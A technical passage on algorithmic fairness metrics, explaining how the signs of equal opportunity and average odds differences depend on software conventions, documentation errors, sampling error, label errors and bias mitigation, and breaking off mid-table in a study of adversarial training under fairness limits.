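Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, extends this approach to fairness criteria in general. Counterexamples like those above count against treating the criteria as necessary or sufficient conditions for fairness, but the criteria can still be useful evidence even if they are sometimes misleading. How strongly a violation suggests unfairness depends on the system's task and on what people already know about it. For example, a large gap between two racial groups has several possible explanations, some of them not innocent, while the same gap between two randomly filled rooms has an innocent one.

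### Two causal stories behind the same data

Hardt and colleagues proved that two different causal stories can produce identical data. The two stories have different moral implications, so the data alone are little help in deciding whether a group is treated unfairly.

Let A be +1 for the privileged group and −1 for the unprivileged group, and let Y be +1 for people who would repay and −1 for people who would default. The two groups are the same size.

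In the first story, 88% of the privileged group and 12% of the unprivileged group would repay. The bank observes each applicant's financial activity X, which equals Y plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The most accurate score, X + A, adds a point for members of the privileged group and deducts one for members of the unprivileged group, so two people with the same financial activity can get different decisions because of their group. Hardt and colleagues say this seems to be a form of profiling.

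In the second story, group membership affects income W, and the chance of repaying depends only on income. The most accurate score is W, and two people with the same income always get the same decision.

To see why the data match, consider the odds of repayment, meaning the chance of repaying divided by the chance of defaulting. In the first story the odds are e^(2A) before the bank looks at financial activity. Observing X multiplies them by e^(2X), which gives

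odds of repayment = e^(2(X + A)) = e^(2 × score)

In the second story, the link between income and repayment is chosen so that the odds are e^(2W), which is again e^(2 × score). The incomes are chosen so that each group has the same distribution of scores as in the first story. Each combination of group, score and outcome therefore occurs equally often in both stories.

In both stories, if the bank approves everyone with at least an even chance of repaying, the TPR is 0.977 in the privileged group and 0.500 in the unprivileged group, and the FPRs are 0.500 and 0.023, so EOD, the FPR gap and AOD are all −0.48. Subtracting A from the score achieves equalized odds in both stories. This removes the use of group membership in the first story but introduces it in the second, where it is what Hardt and colleagues call "corrective discrimination".

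The result covers every measure based only on groups, predictions and outcomes. This includes calibration, the criterion that Long and Hedden favour. It holds in both stories, so an investigator can't use it to distinguish them. Even access to the individual features would not be enough to distinguish them, because W = X + A and the same columns of data fit both stories. The investigator also has to know what the features mean and how they came about.

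Even people who know that the first story is true can also disagree about it. Corbett-Davies and Goel defend using group membership where it improves predictions. In Broward County, women with a risk score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5, so a court that ignored sex would detain some women who were less likely to reoffend than men it released.

### What a negative sign establishes

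In the three-score example, 71% of reliable borrowers get loans in one group and 94% in the other, an EOD of −0.23. The critics see this as a difference in outcomes, which may be a reason for social policy to address why the groups' risks differ, but not as a fault in the bank's procedure. Even calling it a difference in outcomes may overstate what the EOD shows. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, warns that the statistical properties of algorithms have at best a nebulous relationship with what happens to people, which also depends on the organisations that use them.

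For Hellman and Fleisher, the negative sign can be a reason to investigate. Hedden accepts that violations may be prima facie evidence of unfairness, so the two sides are closer in practice than their conclusions suggest. An investigator could begin by calculating the EOD that a single threshold would produce. In the example, this is −0.23, so the different spread of scores explains the whole gap. If the bank's actual EOD were −0.40, something else would have to explain the remaining 0.17. The investigator would still need to check whether the score leaves out useful information, whether the recorded labels are right, and why three times as many unprivileged applicants have a score of 0.2.

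Under the principle of Loi and colleagues, the same −0.23 can be a wrong in itself if actual repayment is what justifies getting a loan. Reliable borrowers in the unprivileged group then have worse prospects than reliable borrowers in the privileged group, and this is wrong even though the bank could not have known who they were. This reading supports EOD better than AOD, which can be zero or positive while reliable borrowers in the unprivileged group do worse. It is also very demanding, because the bank can act only on the evidence it has. If instead a high probability of repayment is what justifies a loan, applicants with equal claims have equal prospects in this example, and the negative sign does not show a wrong.

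## How software packages and papers define and sign the metrics

To interpret a negative gap, an auditor needs to know which group's rate the software subtracted from the other's. Packages differ on this, and in some documentation the text contradicts the formulas.

Besides AIF360 and Clarify, the comparison below covers documentation for four other tools. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* is a user guide to that toolkit. IBM's *Watson OpenScale fairness metrics* describes a product that monitors models in use. *About Algorithmic Fairness*, from the investment company Fidelity, lists the formulas in its open-source library, Jurity. Two Fidelity researchers, Kadıoğlu and Michalský (2024), define the same metrics in *Fairness Evaluation for Uplift Modeling in the Absence of Ground Truth*, a study of marketing campaigns. The company Holistic AI documents its library in a written guide, *Binary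 Classification*, and annotated code, *Source code for holisticai.bias.metrics._classification*.

In the table, the disfavoured group is the unprivileged group, IBM's "monitored" group and Fidelity's "group 1".

| Source and metric | Formula | Order of subtraction | Signed? | Stated meaning of a negative value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIF360, EOD | TPR gap | Unprivileged − privileged | Yes | None given | −0.188 |
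| AIF360, AOD | Mean of TPR and FPR gaps | Unprivileged − privileged | Yes | None given | −0.152 |
| AWS Clarify, recall difference | TPR gap | Favoured − disfavoured | Yes | Higher TPR in the disfavoured group | +0.188 |
| Fairlearn, equalized odds difference | Larger of TPR and FPR gaps | None | No | Cannot occur | 0.188 |
| IBM OpenScale, AOD | Mean of TPR and FPR gaps | Monitored − reference | Yes | None given | −0.152 |
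| Fidelity documentation, average odds | Mean of FPR gap and reversed TPR gap | Group 1 − group 2 for FPR, group 2 − group 1 for TPR | Yes | None given | +0.036 |
| Kadıoğlu and Michalský, average odds | Mean of TPR and FPR gaps | Group 1 − group 2 | Yes | None given | −0.152 |
| Holistic AI guide, AOD | Mean of TPR and FPR gaps | Unprivileged − privileged | Yes | None given | −0.152 |
| Holistic AI code, AOD | Mean of TPR and FPR gaps | Group a − group b | Yes | Bias against group a | +0.152 |

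In the last row, group a is the privileged group, as in the Holistic AI guide. The usual rule for interpreting AIF360's metrics comes from the paper by Bellamy and colleagues, not from the toolkit's documentation.

AIF360 and Clarify report the same gap in TPR with opposite signs. Within AIF360, the sign also depends on which rate the analyst chooses. Its false negative rate difference subtracts in the same order as EOD but compares the shares of reliable borrowers who were refused, so it is +0.188.

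Default settings can also determine the sign. In AIF360's main metrics class, the analyst specifies the privileged and unprivileged groups. A separate AOD function, for use with the machine learning library scikit-learn, treats the group coded 1 as privileged and the label 1 as positive by default. If an analyst has coded the disfavoured group as 1 and keeps the defaults, AOD in the lending example becomes +0.152.

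Clarify's order of subtraction varies by metric. For recall, it subtracts the disfavoured group's value from the favoured group's. AWS's *Difference in Rejection Rates (DRR)* uses the opposite order to compare the share of refused applicants who were unqualified. In the lending example, this share is 18 of 25 in the disfavoured group and 20 of 25 in the favoured group, a difference of −0.08. AWS's *Difference in Conditional Acceptance (DCAcc)* divides the number of qualified applicants in each group by the number accepted, then subtracts the disfavoured group's ratio from the favoured group's, which gives 70/75 − 27/25 = −0.147. All three metrics suggest a bias against the disfavoured group, but only the recall difference is positive.

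Fairlearn avoids these problems by dropping the sign, at the cost of some information. Its guide calculates the equalized odds difference for 18 people in three groups and gets 1.0, the worst possible value. The underlying rates are more informative:

| | Group a | Group b | Group c |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| FPR | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.67 |

The value of 1.0 comes from the FPRs of groups a and b, whereas the largest gap in TPR is 0.20, between groups b and c. A reader cannot tell from the single number which rate produced it or which groups differ. The value is also based on very little data, because group b contains only one person with an unfavourable true label.

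### Errors in the documentation

Fidelity's documentation and its researchers' paper define average odds differently. The documentation subtracts group 2's FPR from group 1's, but subtracts group 1's TPR from group 2's. The average of these two differences is group 2's balanced accuracy minus group 1's, so it measures how much better the classifier separates reliable borrowers from defaulters in group 2 than in group 1. It is zero if a bank favours one group equally among reliable borrowers and defaulters, which is the pattern that AOD detects best.

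The paper's formula subtracts the groups in the same order for both rates, which suggests that the documentation contains a misprint. A user can check which formula the installed version uses by entering the counts from the lending example. A result of 0.152 or −0.152 means that both rates use the same order, and a result of 0.036 means that the TPR term is reversed.

IBM's errors are mostly in its explanations. OpenScale's statistical parity difference is the monitored group's approval rate minus the reference group's, yet IBM says that a value under 0 means "Higher benefits for the monitored group". In the lending example, the difference is 0.50 − 0.75 = −0.25, so a user who relied on this explanation would conclude that the disfavoured group did better. IBM makes the same error on a separate page, *Statistical parity difference evaluation metric*.

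The OpenScale page also describes AOD as the percentage of cases that the model scored incorrectly and as a difference in error rates. Its entry for the error rate difference has the same wording, so someone may have copied the text. The two metrics can have opposite signs. The bank makes the wrong decision about 24% of disfavoured applicants and 15% of favoured ones, so its error rate difference is +0.09, but its AOD is −0.152.

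A newer IBM page on AOD, last updated in July 2025, gives the range as 0.0 to 1.0 but also explains what values under 0 mean. That range would suit the average absolute odds difference, whereas AOD runs from −1 to +1. The page describes a value under 0 as "Biased outcomes for monitored group", which could mean bias against the group or in its favour. It also describes AOD as a difference in false positive and false negative rates. If that description is taken literally, AOD in the lending example is the mean of those two gaps, ½ × (−0.116 + 0.188) = +0.036, the same result as Fidelity's printed formula.

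Holistic AI's guide and code subtract in opposite orders. This is harmless if the user follows the code's rule for reading the result, but the guide seems to have kept one of the code's rules after reversing the formula. The guide defines disparate impact as the unprivileged group's success rate divided by the privileged group's, and describes values below 0.8 as unfair to the privileged group. With approval rates of 50% and 75%, the ratio is 0.67, which doesn't disadvantage the group with the 75% rate. The guide also defines the success rate as true positives divided by all positive predictions, which is the PPV and would give 80% and 87% instead of 50% and 75%. The code correctly uses the share of people with a positive prediction.

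The sample data in Holistic AI's code show a problem with the reading rule. The classifier is right about all four people in group a and wrong about four of the six in group b. The documentation gives an EOD of +0.33 and an AOD of −0.33. Under the reading rule, the first means bias against group b and the second means bias against group a. Both results are arithmetically correct. AOD is negative because everyone in group b whose true label is unfavourable gets a favourable prediction, and the formula counts those mistakes as a benefit to the group.

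AWS's page on rejection rates uses one ratio in its worked example and the inverse in its explanation. The example divides the number of unqualified people refused by the number of refusals, while the explanation divides refusals by unqualified applicants. Inverting the ratios in the lending example changes the result from −0.08 to 25/18 − 25/20 = +0.14. According to the page, positive values indicate a possible bias against the favoured group, so the choice of ratio would reverse the conclusion.

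Equalized odds doesn't require demographic parity, and the two usually conflict when groups have different base rates. Fairlearn's documentation mistakenly calls equalized odds the stricter criterion, describing it as requiring equal error rates as well as predictions that are independent of group membership.

### Names and absolute values

The abbreviation "EOD" can stand for equal opportunity difference or equalized odds difference. AIF360 offers both, and they are easy to confuse because they are often the same size. In the lending example, both have size 0.188 because the TPR gap is larger than the FPR gap. They differ for the bank that chose carefully in one group and by lot in the other, where the equal opportunity difference is −0.214 and the equalized odds difference is 0.500.

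The Alan Turing Institute's *Equal Opportunity Difference* defines the metric in two ways, first as the difference in TPR between protected and privileged groups, then as the maximum difference across demographic groups. Only the first definition requires a privileged group and allows negative values. The institute's *Average Odds Difference* credits that metric to the 2016 paper by Hardt and colleagues, which doesn't define it.

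The word "odds" adds to the confusion. In statistics, odds are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Among reliable borrowers in the lending example, the odds of approval are 13 to 1 in the favoured group and about 2.9 to 1 in the disfavoured group, but AOD uses neither figure. A Fairlearn developer raised this objection when contributors discussed adding an average odds metric. The developers preferred to give the equalized odds function an option to average the absolute gaps. AIF360 offers this average under two names, average absolute odds difference and average odds error.

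Some tools use ratios instead of differences. Lightning AI's *Group Fairness* describes a function in the TorchMetrics library that reports an equal opportunity ratio, so perfect equality is 1, not 0. Default settings can also change between versions. Oracle's statistical parity scorer combines subgroup results by taking the maximum by default in one version of the documentation and the mean in another, so the same command could give different results on the same predictions.

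Researchers often take absolute values because they want to limit unfairness in either direction. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures demographic disparity by the absolute gap in positive predictions, or by the largest gap between any pair when there are more than two groups. Its method estimates a confidence interval for the signed gap, then takes whichever end is further from zero. For instance, an interval from −0.12 to +0.03 gives an upper bound of 0.12. This bound is enough to check whether the gap stays within a limit, but it doesn't show the gap's direction.

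Arthur and colleagues' rule for interpreting the sign contradicts their order of subtraction. They also print an equation that defines EOD as the absolute difference between two groups' TPRs, but they can't have used it, because their results include negative values such as −0.217.

The results suggest that the stated order of subtraction may be wrong and the reading rule right. On the income data, the adjusted classifier gave men and women favourable predictions at the same rate, with a TPR gap of −0.217 and an FPR gap of −0.148. In the original data, women have high incomes less often than men. If women also had the lower TPR and FPR, as the printed equations imply, they would get favourable predictions at a lower rate than men, provided the classifier is better than chance for men. The figures would fit if the researchers actually subtracted women's rates from men's, or if low income was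 the positive label, and the paper alone isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

Arthur and colleagues also call a higher FPR in the unprivileged group an unfair disadvantage in three datasets. But a positive prediction means a high income in one dataset, reoffending in another and a risk of heart disease in the third, so one rule can't fit all three.

### Acceptable ranges

The range of values considered fair also varies by source. Holistic AI treats values of EOD and AOD between −0.1 and +0.1 as fair, while Kadıoğlu and Michalský allow −0.2 to +0.2. The lending example, with an EOD of −0.188 and an AOD of −0.152, falls outside the first range but within the second on both metrics.

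Kadıoğlu and Michalský base their limits on the "80% rule" in US guidelines on employee selection. Under that rule, a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the other group's. They convert this into a maximum difference of 0.2, but the two limits are the same only when the higher rate is 100%. In the lending example, the disfavoured group's TPR is 79.8% of the favoured group's, so it fails an 80% test even though the difference is within 0.2.

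Fairlearn says that the rule has no validity outside US employment law, where a breach can help to establish an initial case of discrimination that a court then examines further. It also says that using the rule elsewhere can give people an unjustified sense of legal safety. An auditor who wants a limit for EOD therefore needs to justify it by the harm that a refusal causes in the case at hand.

### Whether people understand the criteria

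*Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (Saha, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) used online surveys to test whether the public understood demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. Participants read a plain-language fairness rule for a decision such as hiring, then answered questions that required applying it. People with more education tended to score higher. Equal opportunity, when described in terms of false negatives, was harder to understand than demographic parity. People who understood a rule better tended to view it more negatively, so public approval of a fairness rule may partly reflect misunderstanding.

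The surveys tested the criteria, not the signed scores, which take more steps to interpret. To interpret an EOD of −0.188, a reader must know what counts as positive, which group is privileged and which rate comes first in the subtraction. The contradictions in IBM's documentation and in the paper by Arthur and colleagues show that specialists also make mistakes with these steps. Plain statements such as "the bank approved 74% of reliable borrowers in the disfavoured group and 93% in the favoured group" avoid most of these steps.

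### What a report must state

For readers to interpret the sign of EOD or AOD, a report must state:

- which label is positive, and whether a positive prediction helps or harms the person who receives it
- which group is privileged, and why the analyst chose it
- the metric's full name and formula, including the order of subtraction for each rate
- whether the analyst took absolute values, and if so whether before or after averaging
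- how the analyst combined the results if there are more than two groups
- the software package and version, with any settings that affect the groups or labels
- each group's TPR and FPR, with the counts behind them

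## How sampling error and faulty labels affect the sign

The sign of EOD or AOD can be wrong even when everyone reads it correctly, so a report needs the counts behind each rate. The people in the test data are a sample, and another sample from the same population would give somewhat different rates. The labels the auditor treats as true may also be mistaken. More data of the same kind reduces sampling error but not labeling error.

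### Standard errors and intervals

The standard error of a gap is the typical size of its sampling error. For EOD it is

standard error of EOD = √[TPR × (1 − TPR) ÷ n for the unprivileged group + TPR × (1 − TPR) ÷ n for the privileged group]

where n counts only the people in that group whose true label is favourable. The FPR gap has the same formula with FPR in place of TPR, and n then counts the people whose true label is unfavourable. Different people determine the two gaps, so their sampling errors are independent, and

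standard error of AOD = ½ × √[(standard error of EOD)² + (standard error of FPR gap)²]

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured value. If an auditor drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the population's value.

The lending example from AWS has 150 applicants, but EOD depends on only 97 of them, 70 in the favoured group and 27 in the disfavoured group.

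| | Measured value | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| EOD | −0.188 | 0.090 | −0.36 to −0.01 |
| FPR gap | −0.116 | 0.122 | −0.35 to +0.12 |
| AOD | −0.152 | 0.076 | −0.30 to 0.00 |
| Balanced accuracy gap | −0.036 | 0.076 | −0.18 to +0.11 |

EOD is probably negative, though its size could be anything from trivial to twice the measured value. The sign of the FPR gap is unknown, so the data don't show whether the bank approves both repayers and defaulters in the disfavoured group at lower rates, or is just worse at distinguishing repayers from defaulters in that group. If the rates stayed the same, the bank would need a little over four times as many defaulters in each group to establish that the FPR gap is negative. The upper end of the interval for AOD is −0.004, so AOD looks about as clearly negative as EOD, even though the FPR gap, one of its two components, could have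 either sign.

The 27 reliable borrowers in the disfavoured group account for 88% of the variance of EOD (the square of its standard error). Adding more favoured applicants would lower the standard error from 0.090 to 0.084 at best. Fairlearn's guide warns that a low base rate makes this problem worse. In a group of 200 people with a base rate of 5%, only ten people count towards EOD.

When the true gap is small, sampling error often reverses the sign. If the population's EOD is −0.05 and the standard error is 0.09, about 29% of samples will give a positive value. Four times as much data reduces this to about 13%.

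*Fairness Theatre* calculated 216 intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples from the test data with replacement and recalculating the metric each time. It kept each method's learned settings fixed, so the intervals leave out the variation that retraining would add.

### Tests for small groups

The formulas rely on a normal approximation, which fails in small groups. If a bank approves all five reliable borrowers in a group, the estimated TPR is 1 and the formula gives a sampling error of zero, even though the group's true TPR could be well below 1.

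*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the normal approximation only if all four counts are at least 30. For EOD, these are the numbers of reliable borrowers approved and refused in each group. If any count is smaller, the paper uses a Bayesian method. This method treats every possible approval rate as equally likely at first, then updates on the counts. It draws many pairs of rates from the resulting distributions, one rate for each group, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences. The lending example has counts as low as 5, so the Bayesian method applies. It gives an interval for EOD of about −0.37 to −0.03, which is close to the first interval and still excludes zero.

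The same paper calculates how large a group must be for a test to show that it is disadvantaged. These calculations use approval rates rather than TPRs. If the classifier refuses half of the population, a group of ten needs at least nine refusals to show a significant disadvantage. If it refuses 90% of the population, the group needs at least 35 members, all refused. In a smaller group, even refusing every member would not produce a significant result.

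Ferrara and colleagues present their test as a replacement for fixed limits such as ±0.1, which treat a group of ten the same as a group of ten thousand. They split datasets on income and reoffending at random 20 times each. For one small group, a fixed limit signalled unfairness in roughly half of the splits, while their test consistently found too little evidence of it. For one large group, the test detected a gap that was too small to exceed the limit. However, a non-significant result can mean either that the gap is small or that the group is small. The interval shows which is the case, but an auditor who reports only "no violation detected" leaves that information out.

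Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, test equal opportunity with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among the players who produced it. Here the players are the two groups and the total is the classifier's TPR relative to a baseline of 0.5, the TPR of random guessing. With two groups, the difference between their Shapley values is just the TPR gap divided by 0.5, and the test reduces to the standard test for comparing two proportions:

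z = TPR gap ÷ √[pooled TPR × (1 − pooled TPR) × (1 ÷ n of one group + 1 ÷ n of the other)]

The pooled TPR is the rate for both groups together. In the lending example, z is −2.52. If there were no true gap, about 1.2% of samples would give a z at least that far from zero. Using each group's own TPR, as in the formula for the standard error, changes z to −2.09 and the percentage to 3.6%.

Amri-Jouidel and colleagues used census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 and found a difference of 0.482 in favour of men, with an interval from 0.407 to 0.557. Halving these figures undoes the scaling and gives an EOD of −0.24, with an interval from −0.28 to −0.20. This interval is slightly too narrow because it uses the pooled rate, even though the groups' rates clearly differ. Separate rates would give about −0.29 to −0.20. The sign is secure with either interval, since the test data included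 501 women and 2,862 men with high incomes. After the researchers adjusted the predictions to satisfy equalized odds, EOD was −0.02, with an interval from −0.06 to +0.01. They describe this as no significant disparity, but a gap of 6 points against women would also fit the data.

### Why absolute values come out too high

Sampling errors in a signed gap cancel over many samples, because some are positive and some are negative. Taking absolute values makes them all positive. If there is no true gap and the standard error is 0.09, then

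expected absolute gap = 0.09 × √(2 ÷ π) ≈ 0.07

An auditor who reports only absolute values would thus report a gap of 7 percentage points, on average, for a classifier that has none. The overestimate is largest when the true gap is small. A true EOD of −0.05 would appear as 0.08 on average, while one of −0.19 would appear as 0.19.

Sampling error has a worse effect on metrics that take the larger of two gaps. With the standard errors from the lending example, a classifier that satisfies equalized odds exactly would still have an average equalized odds difference of 0.12 across samples, so a typical sample would exceed a limit of 0.1.

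*De-biasing "bias" measurement*, by Lum, Zhang and Bower, examines the same problem for many groups. It covers six ways to summarise how much a rate varies between groups, including the highest rate minus the lowest. In simulations, the researchers divided about 5,000 people equally into between 5 and 150 groups, set a true rate for each group and compared the measured summary with the true one. All six summaries were too high on average, and the error grew as the groups became smaller and more numerous. An auditor could therefore conclude that a model is less fair by language than by age just because there are more languages than age bands.

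For the variance between groups, the size of the error has a simple formula:

expected measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error of the groups' rates

Suppose there are 100 groups of 50 people and every group has a true rate of 80%. Each measured rate has a standard error of 5.7 percentage points, and the highest will typically exceed the lowest by about 28 points, even though the true rates are equal.

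Subtracting the average squared standard error corrects the estimate itself but not bootstrap intervals, because resampling the data adds sampling error a second time. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract roughly twice as much from each bootstrap result. They tested the three versions on 100 groups with 5,000 people in total, repeating each simulation 1,000 times.

| How often a 95% interval contained the true variance | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
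|---|---|---|---|
| Same true rate, equal group sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Same true rate, unequal group sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Different true rates, equal group sizes | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Different true rates, unequal group sizes | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

They then trained a model on the census income data and compared TPRs across five racial groups and eight age groups. Some groups were tiny, such as people aged 86 to 95, who made up 0.1% of the test data. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences in TPR by race and by age, while the double-corrected ones included zero. The apparent differences could therefore have come from the small groups' sampling error, though this doesn't show that the TPRs are equal.

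Testing many subgroups can also produce false alarms, even when each test is sound. Combining five racial groups with eight age groups gives 40 subgroups. If none had a true gap and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 87%. Fairlearn recommends correcting for this. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Correcting for just two tests widens the interval for EOD in the lending example to between −0.39 and +0.01. Because this interval includes zero, the sign of EOD is no longer established.

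### When the labels are wrong

Whether label errors change the sign depends on whose labels are wrong. Suppose each group has 100 people who would repay and 100 who would default. The bank approves 20 defaulters in each group, along with 80 reliable borrowers in the privileged group and 60 in the unprivileged group. The privileged group's labels are all correct, but the records wrongly list 30 of the unprivileged group's reliable borrowers as defaulters.

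| Unprivileged group | Correct labels | 30 errors spread at random | 30 errors, all among refused people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as reliable | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Of these, approved | 60 | 42 | 60 |
| Recorded as defaulters | 100 | 130 | 130 |
| Of these, approved | 20 | 38 | 20 |
| EOD | −0.20 | −0.20 | +0.06 |
| FPR gap | 0.00 | +0.09 | −0.05 |
| AOD | −0.10 | −0.05 | +0.01 |

If the errors are random, the 70 people still recorded as reliable are a fair sample of the original 100, so EOD doesn't change. The FPR gap does change, because the people recorded as defaulters now include 30 reliable borrowers, 18 of whom the bank approved. In the last column, the errors have removed most of the bank's mistakes from the record. EOD becomes positive, which would usually be read as an advantage for the unprivileged group. Such errors are plausible when the classifier and the people who assigned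 the labels relied on the same misleading information. A larger sample would only make the wrong answer look more certain, since with a hundred times as many people, the interval for EOD would run from about +0.05 to +0.07.

*Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (Liao and Naghizadeh, 2022) examines whether lending thresholds that satisfy a fairness criterion on faulty data also satisfy it on the correct data. The paper proves that random errors of the kind in the middle column preserve equal TPRs and demographic parity but not equal FPRs. If the faulty records instead list some of the advantaged group's defaulters as reliable, equal FPRs and demographic parity still hold, but equal TPRs generally do not. By the same reasoning, EOD as a measurement is robust to random errors about people who would repay, and the FPR gap is robust to random errors about people who would default. AOD is robust to neither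 kind of error because it includes both rates.

TPRs can stay equal while both groups do worse. When the disadvantaged group's labels understate repayment, the lender raises its thresholds for everyone, and fewer reliable borrowers in either group get loans. Errors in the features, such as credit scores that are systematically too low for one group, generally violate all three criteria.

Liao and Naghizadeh checked these results on the credit-score data that Hardt and colleagues had used, lowering the recorded chance that Black borrowers would repay. Demographic parity and equal TPRs still held, while the gap in FPRs rose from under 0.01 to about 0.04. Experiments with income data and German credit data mostly gave the same results, except that equal TPRs also held despite false favourable labels for older German applicants, partly because few of those applicants were bad risks.

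An auditor may not notice faulty labels, because they can leave a model's accuracy almost unchanged. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), flipping 20% of the favourable labels in a disadvantaged group changed the balanced accuracy of logistic regression models by only about one percentage point on income and reoffending data. The measured gap between groups may also shrink while the gap against clean labels grows. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) studies models that mark regions in images, and scores them by how well the marked region overlaps with the labelled one. On photographs of faces, raising label corruption from 50% to 75% reduced the measured gap from 11.4% to 10.0%, while the gap against clean labels grew from 5.5% to 17.0%.

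### How much label error would overturn a finding

Auditors rarely know how many labels are wrong, but they can calculate how many would have to be wrong to change the result. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) developed this approach in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* for tools that predict reoffending. The labels for these tools come from arrest records, so some people labelled as not reoffending did reoffend but were not arrested.

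In lending terms, let L be the share of a group recorded as reliable, and A the share both recorded as reliable and approved. If a share α of the group has a favourable label by mistake, the true TPR must satisfy

(A − α) ÷ (L − α) ≤ true TPR ≤ A ÷ (L − α)

The lower limit applies if the bank approved everyone with a wrong label, and the upper limit if it refused them all. In the disfavoured group of the lending example, L is 0.54 and A is 0.40. Five wrong labels among the 50 people (α = 0.10) would leave EOD negative, between −0.25 and −0.02. With six, the range is −0.26 to +0.02, so six is the smallest number of such errors that could reverse the sign. This could happen only if all six people were among the seven supposedly reliable borrowers whom the bank refused.

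Fogliato and colleagues applied their bounds to COMPAS, a commercial tool. With "will reoffend" as the positive label, Black defendants had the higher false positive rate and white defendants the higher false negative rate. To simplify the analysis, the researchers assumed that the records were correct for Black defendants but missed some white reoffenders. Counting these hidden reoffenders would shrink the false positive gap only if the tool had rated fewer than 23% of them as high risk, and the false negative gap only if it had rated more than about 52% of them as high risk, so it couldn't shrink both. The researchers then added enough hidden reoffenders, 12% of white defendants, to equalise the two groups' reoffending rates. Most ways of distributing them made the disparities larger.

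Findings about calibration were more fragile. COMPAS passed a test of calibration by race, but 20 hidden reoffenders would have made it fail if they all had a risk score of 8. In data from Pennsylvania, a tool the researchers built overestimated white offenders' risk of rearrest. That bias could disappear if 3% of white offenders were hidden reoffenders, and it could reverse if more than about 13% were. These are worst cases, because they assume the hidden reoffenders have the scores that would change the result most. Better evidence about who escapes arrest would narrow the bounds.

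### Outcomes known only for approved people

A bank can observe repayment only for the people it lends to. If it refuses a reliable borrower, it never finds out that the person would have repaid. Researchers call outcomes recorded this way selective labels.

If an auditor leaves out the people the bank refused, whose outcomes are missing, the TPR is 1 in both groups because every remaining reliable borrower was approved. EOD is then zero whatever the bank did. Recording the refused people as defaulters also makes EOD zero. In the lending example, this second method changes EOD from −0.188 to 0 but leaves the FPR gap at about −0.12.

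More often, an auditor estimates the missing outcomes. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) derives what happens if the labels are correct for approved people but only estimates for the rest:

measured TPR = true TPR × (true share of reliable borrowers ÷ recorded share of reliable borrowers)

In the last column of the table of label errors, half of the unprivileged group would repay but the recorded figure is 35%, so the measured TPR is 0.60 × 0.50 ÷ 0.35 = 0.86. If the records understate repayment by the same proportion in both groups, both TPRs rise by the same factor and EOD keeps its sign. The sign reverses if the records understate repayment by enough in the worse-treated group alone.

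The bank could instead approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse and see who repays. This gives correct labels for an unbiased sample, but the bank will make some bad loans, and the small sample makes sampling error a problem again. In the lending example, the bank refused 25 people in the disfavoured group. A tenth of them is two or three people, too few to estimate how many of the 25 would have repaid.

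## Experiments on what bias mitigation does to the signs

Better data can establish the sign of a classifier's gap, but bias mitigation, which means altering the classifier to make it fairer, may change that sign. Pre-processing methods change the training data, in-processing methods change how the classifier learns, and post-processing methods change its predictions afterwards, as the 2016 repair by Hardt and colleagues does. Their credit-score study included a sign reversal under demographic parity, and later experiments measured how gaps change during mitigation.

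### The AI Fairness 360 evaluation

When Bellamy and colleagues released AIF360 in 2018, they tested its nine mitigation methods on three datasets: census income (45,222 records), COMPAS (6,167) and German credit (1,000). They split each dataset at random 25 times, using 50% of the records for training, 20% for validation and 30% for testing. Most of the classifiers were logistic regressions or random forests, which combine many decision trees. They measured EOD, AOD, the difference in approval rates and the ratio of approval rates. All four metrics show which group is favored, since the differences keep their signs and the ratio can be above or below 1.

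On the income data, the four metrics looked correlated in the plots, but no correlation coefficient was calculated. They also varied far more between splits than accuracy did, partly because accuracy uses everyone in the test data. The variation was much larger for the German credit data, where each test set had only 300 people.

Reweighing, which gives each combination of group and label its own weight in training, improved fairness with little loss of accuracy. Reject option classification takes the cases where the classifier's prediction is least certain and gives favourable predictions to the unprivileged group and unfavourable ones to the privileged group. It improved fairness considerably, but it reduced accuracy significantly and was brittle. The two post-processing methods designed for equalized odds had little effect.

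Two correlated metrics can still reach zero at different points, so a method that brings one to zero may push the other past zero.

### A limit that reverses EOD

*Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, by Pablo Rivas and Jeremy Frank, shows this happening. They used the same 45,222 income records, with an income above $50,000 as the favourable label. About 31% of the men and 11% of the women had that label. The study is mainly about adversarial attacks, which are small changes to the inputs designed to make a classifier err, so they trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on attacked examples. Neither model used a person's sex to make predictions.

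During training, the squared gap between men's and women's average scores had to stay below a limit. Rivas and Frank tried five limits, from 0.025, which allows a score gap of up to about 16 percentage points, down to 0.005, which allows up to about 7. The limits apply to scores, so they don't guarantee any particular gap in yes-or-no predictions. Rivas and Frank ran each experiment with three random seeds, and each seed changed both the data split and the training.

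The paper subtracts women's rates from men's, so the table below reverses all its signs to treat women as the unprivileged group. The figures are averages in percentage points under the strongest attack tested, which could change six numerical features, such as age and weekly working hours, by up to 0.3 standard deviations. The ± values are standard deviations across the three seeds.

| Limit | Approval gap, logistic regression | EOD, logistic regression | Approval gap, neural network | EOD, neural network |
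|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −19.2 | −16.1 ± 4.4 | −18.9 | −9.9 ± 5.0 |
| 0.025 | −15.4 | −9.8 ± 6.4 | −14.8 | −1.8 ± 4.5 |
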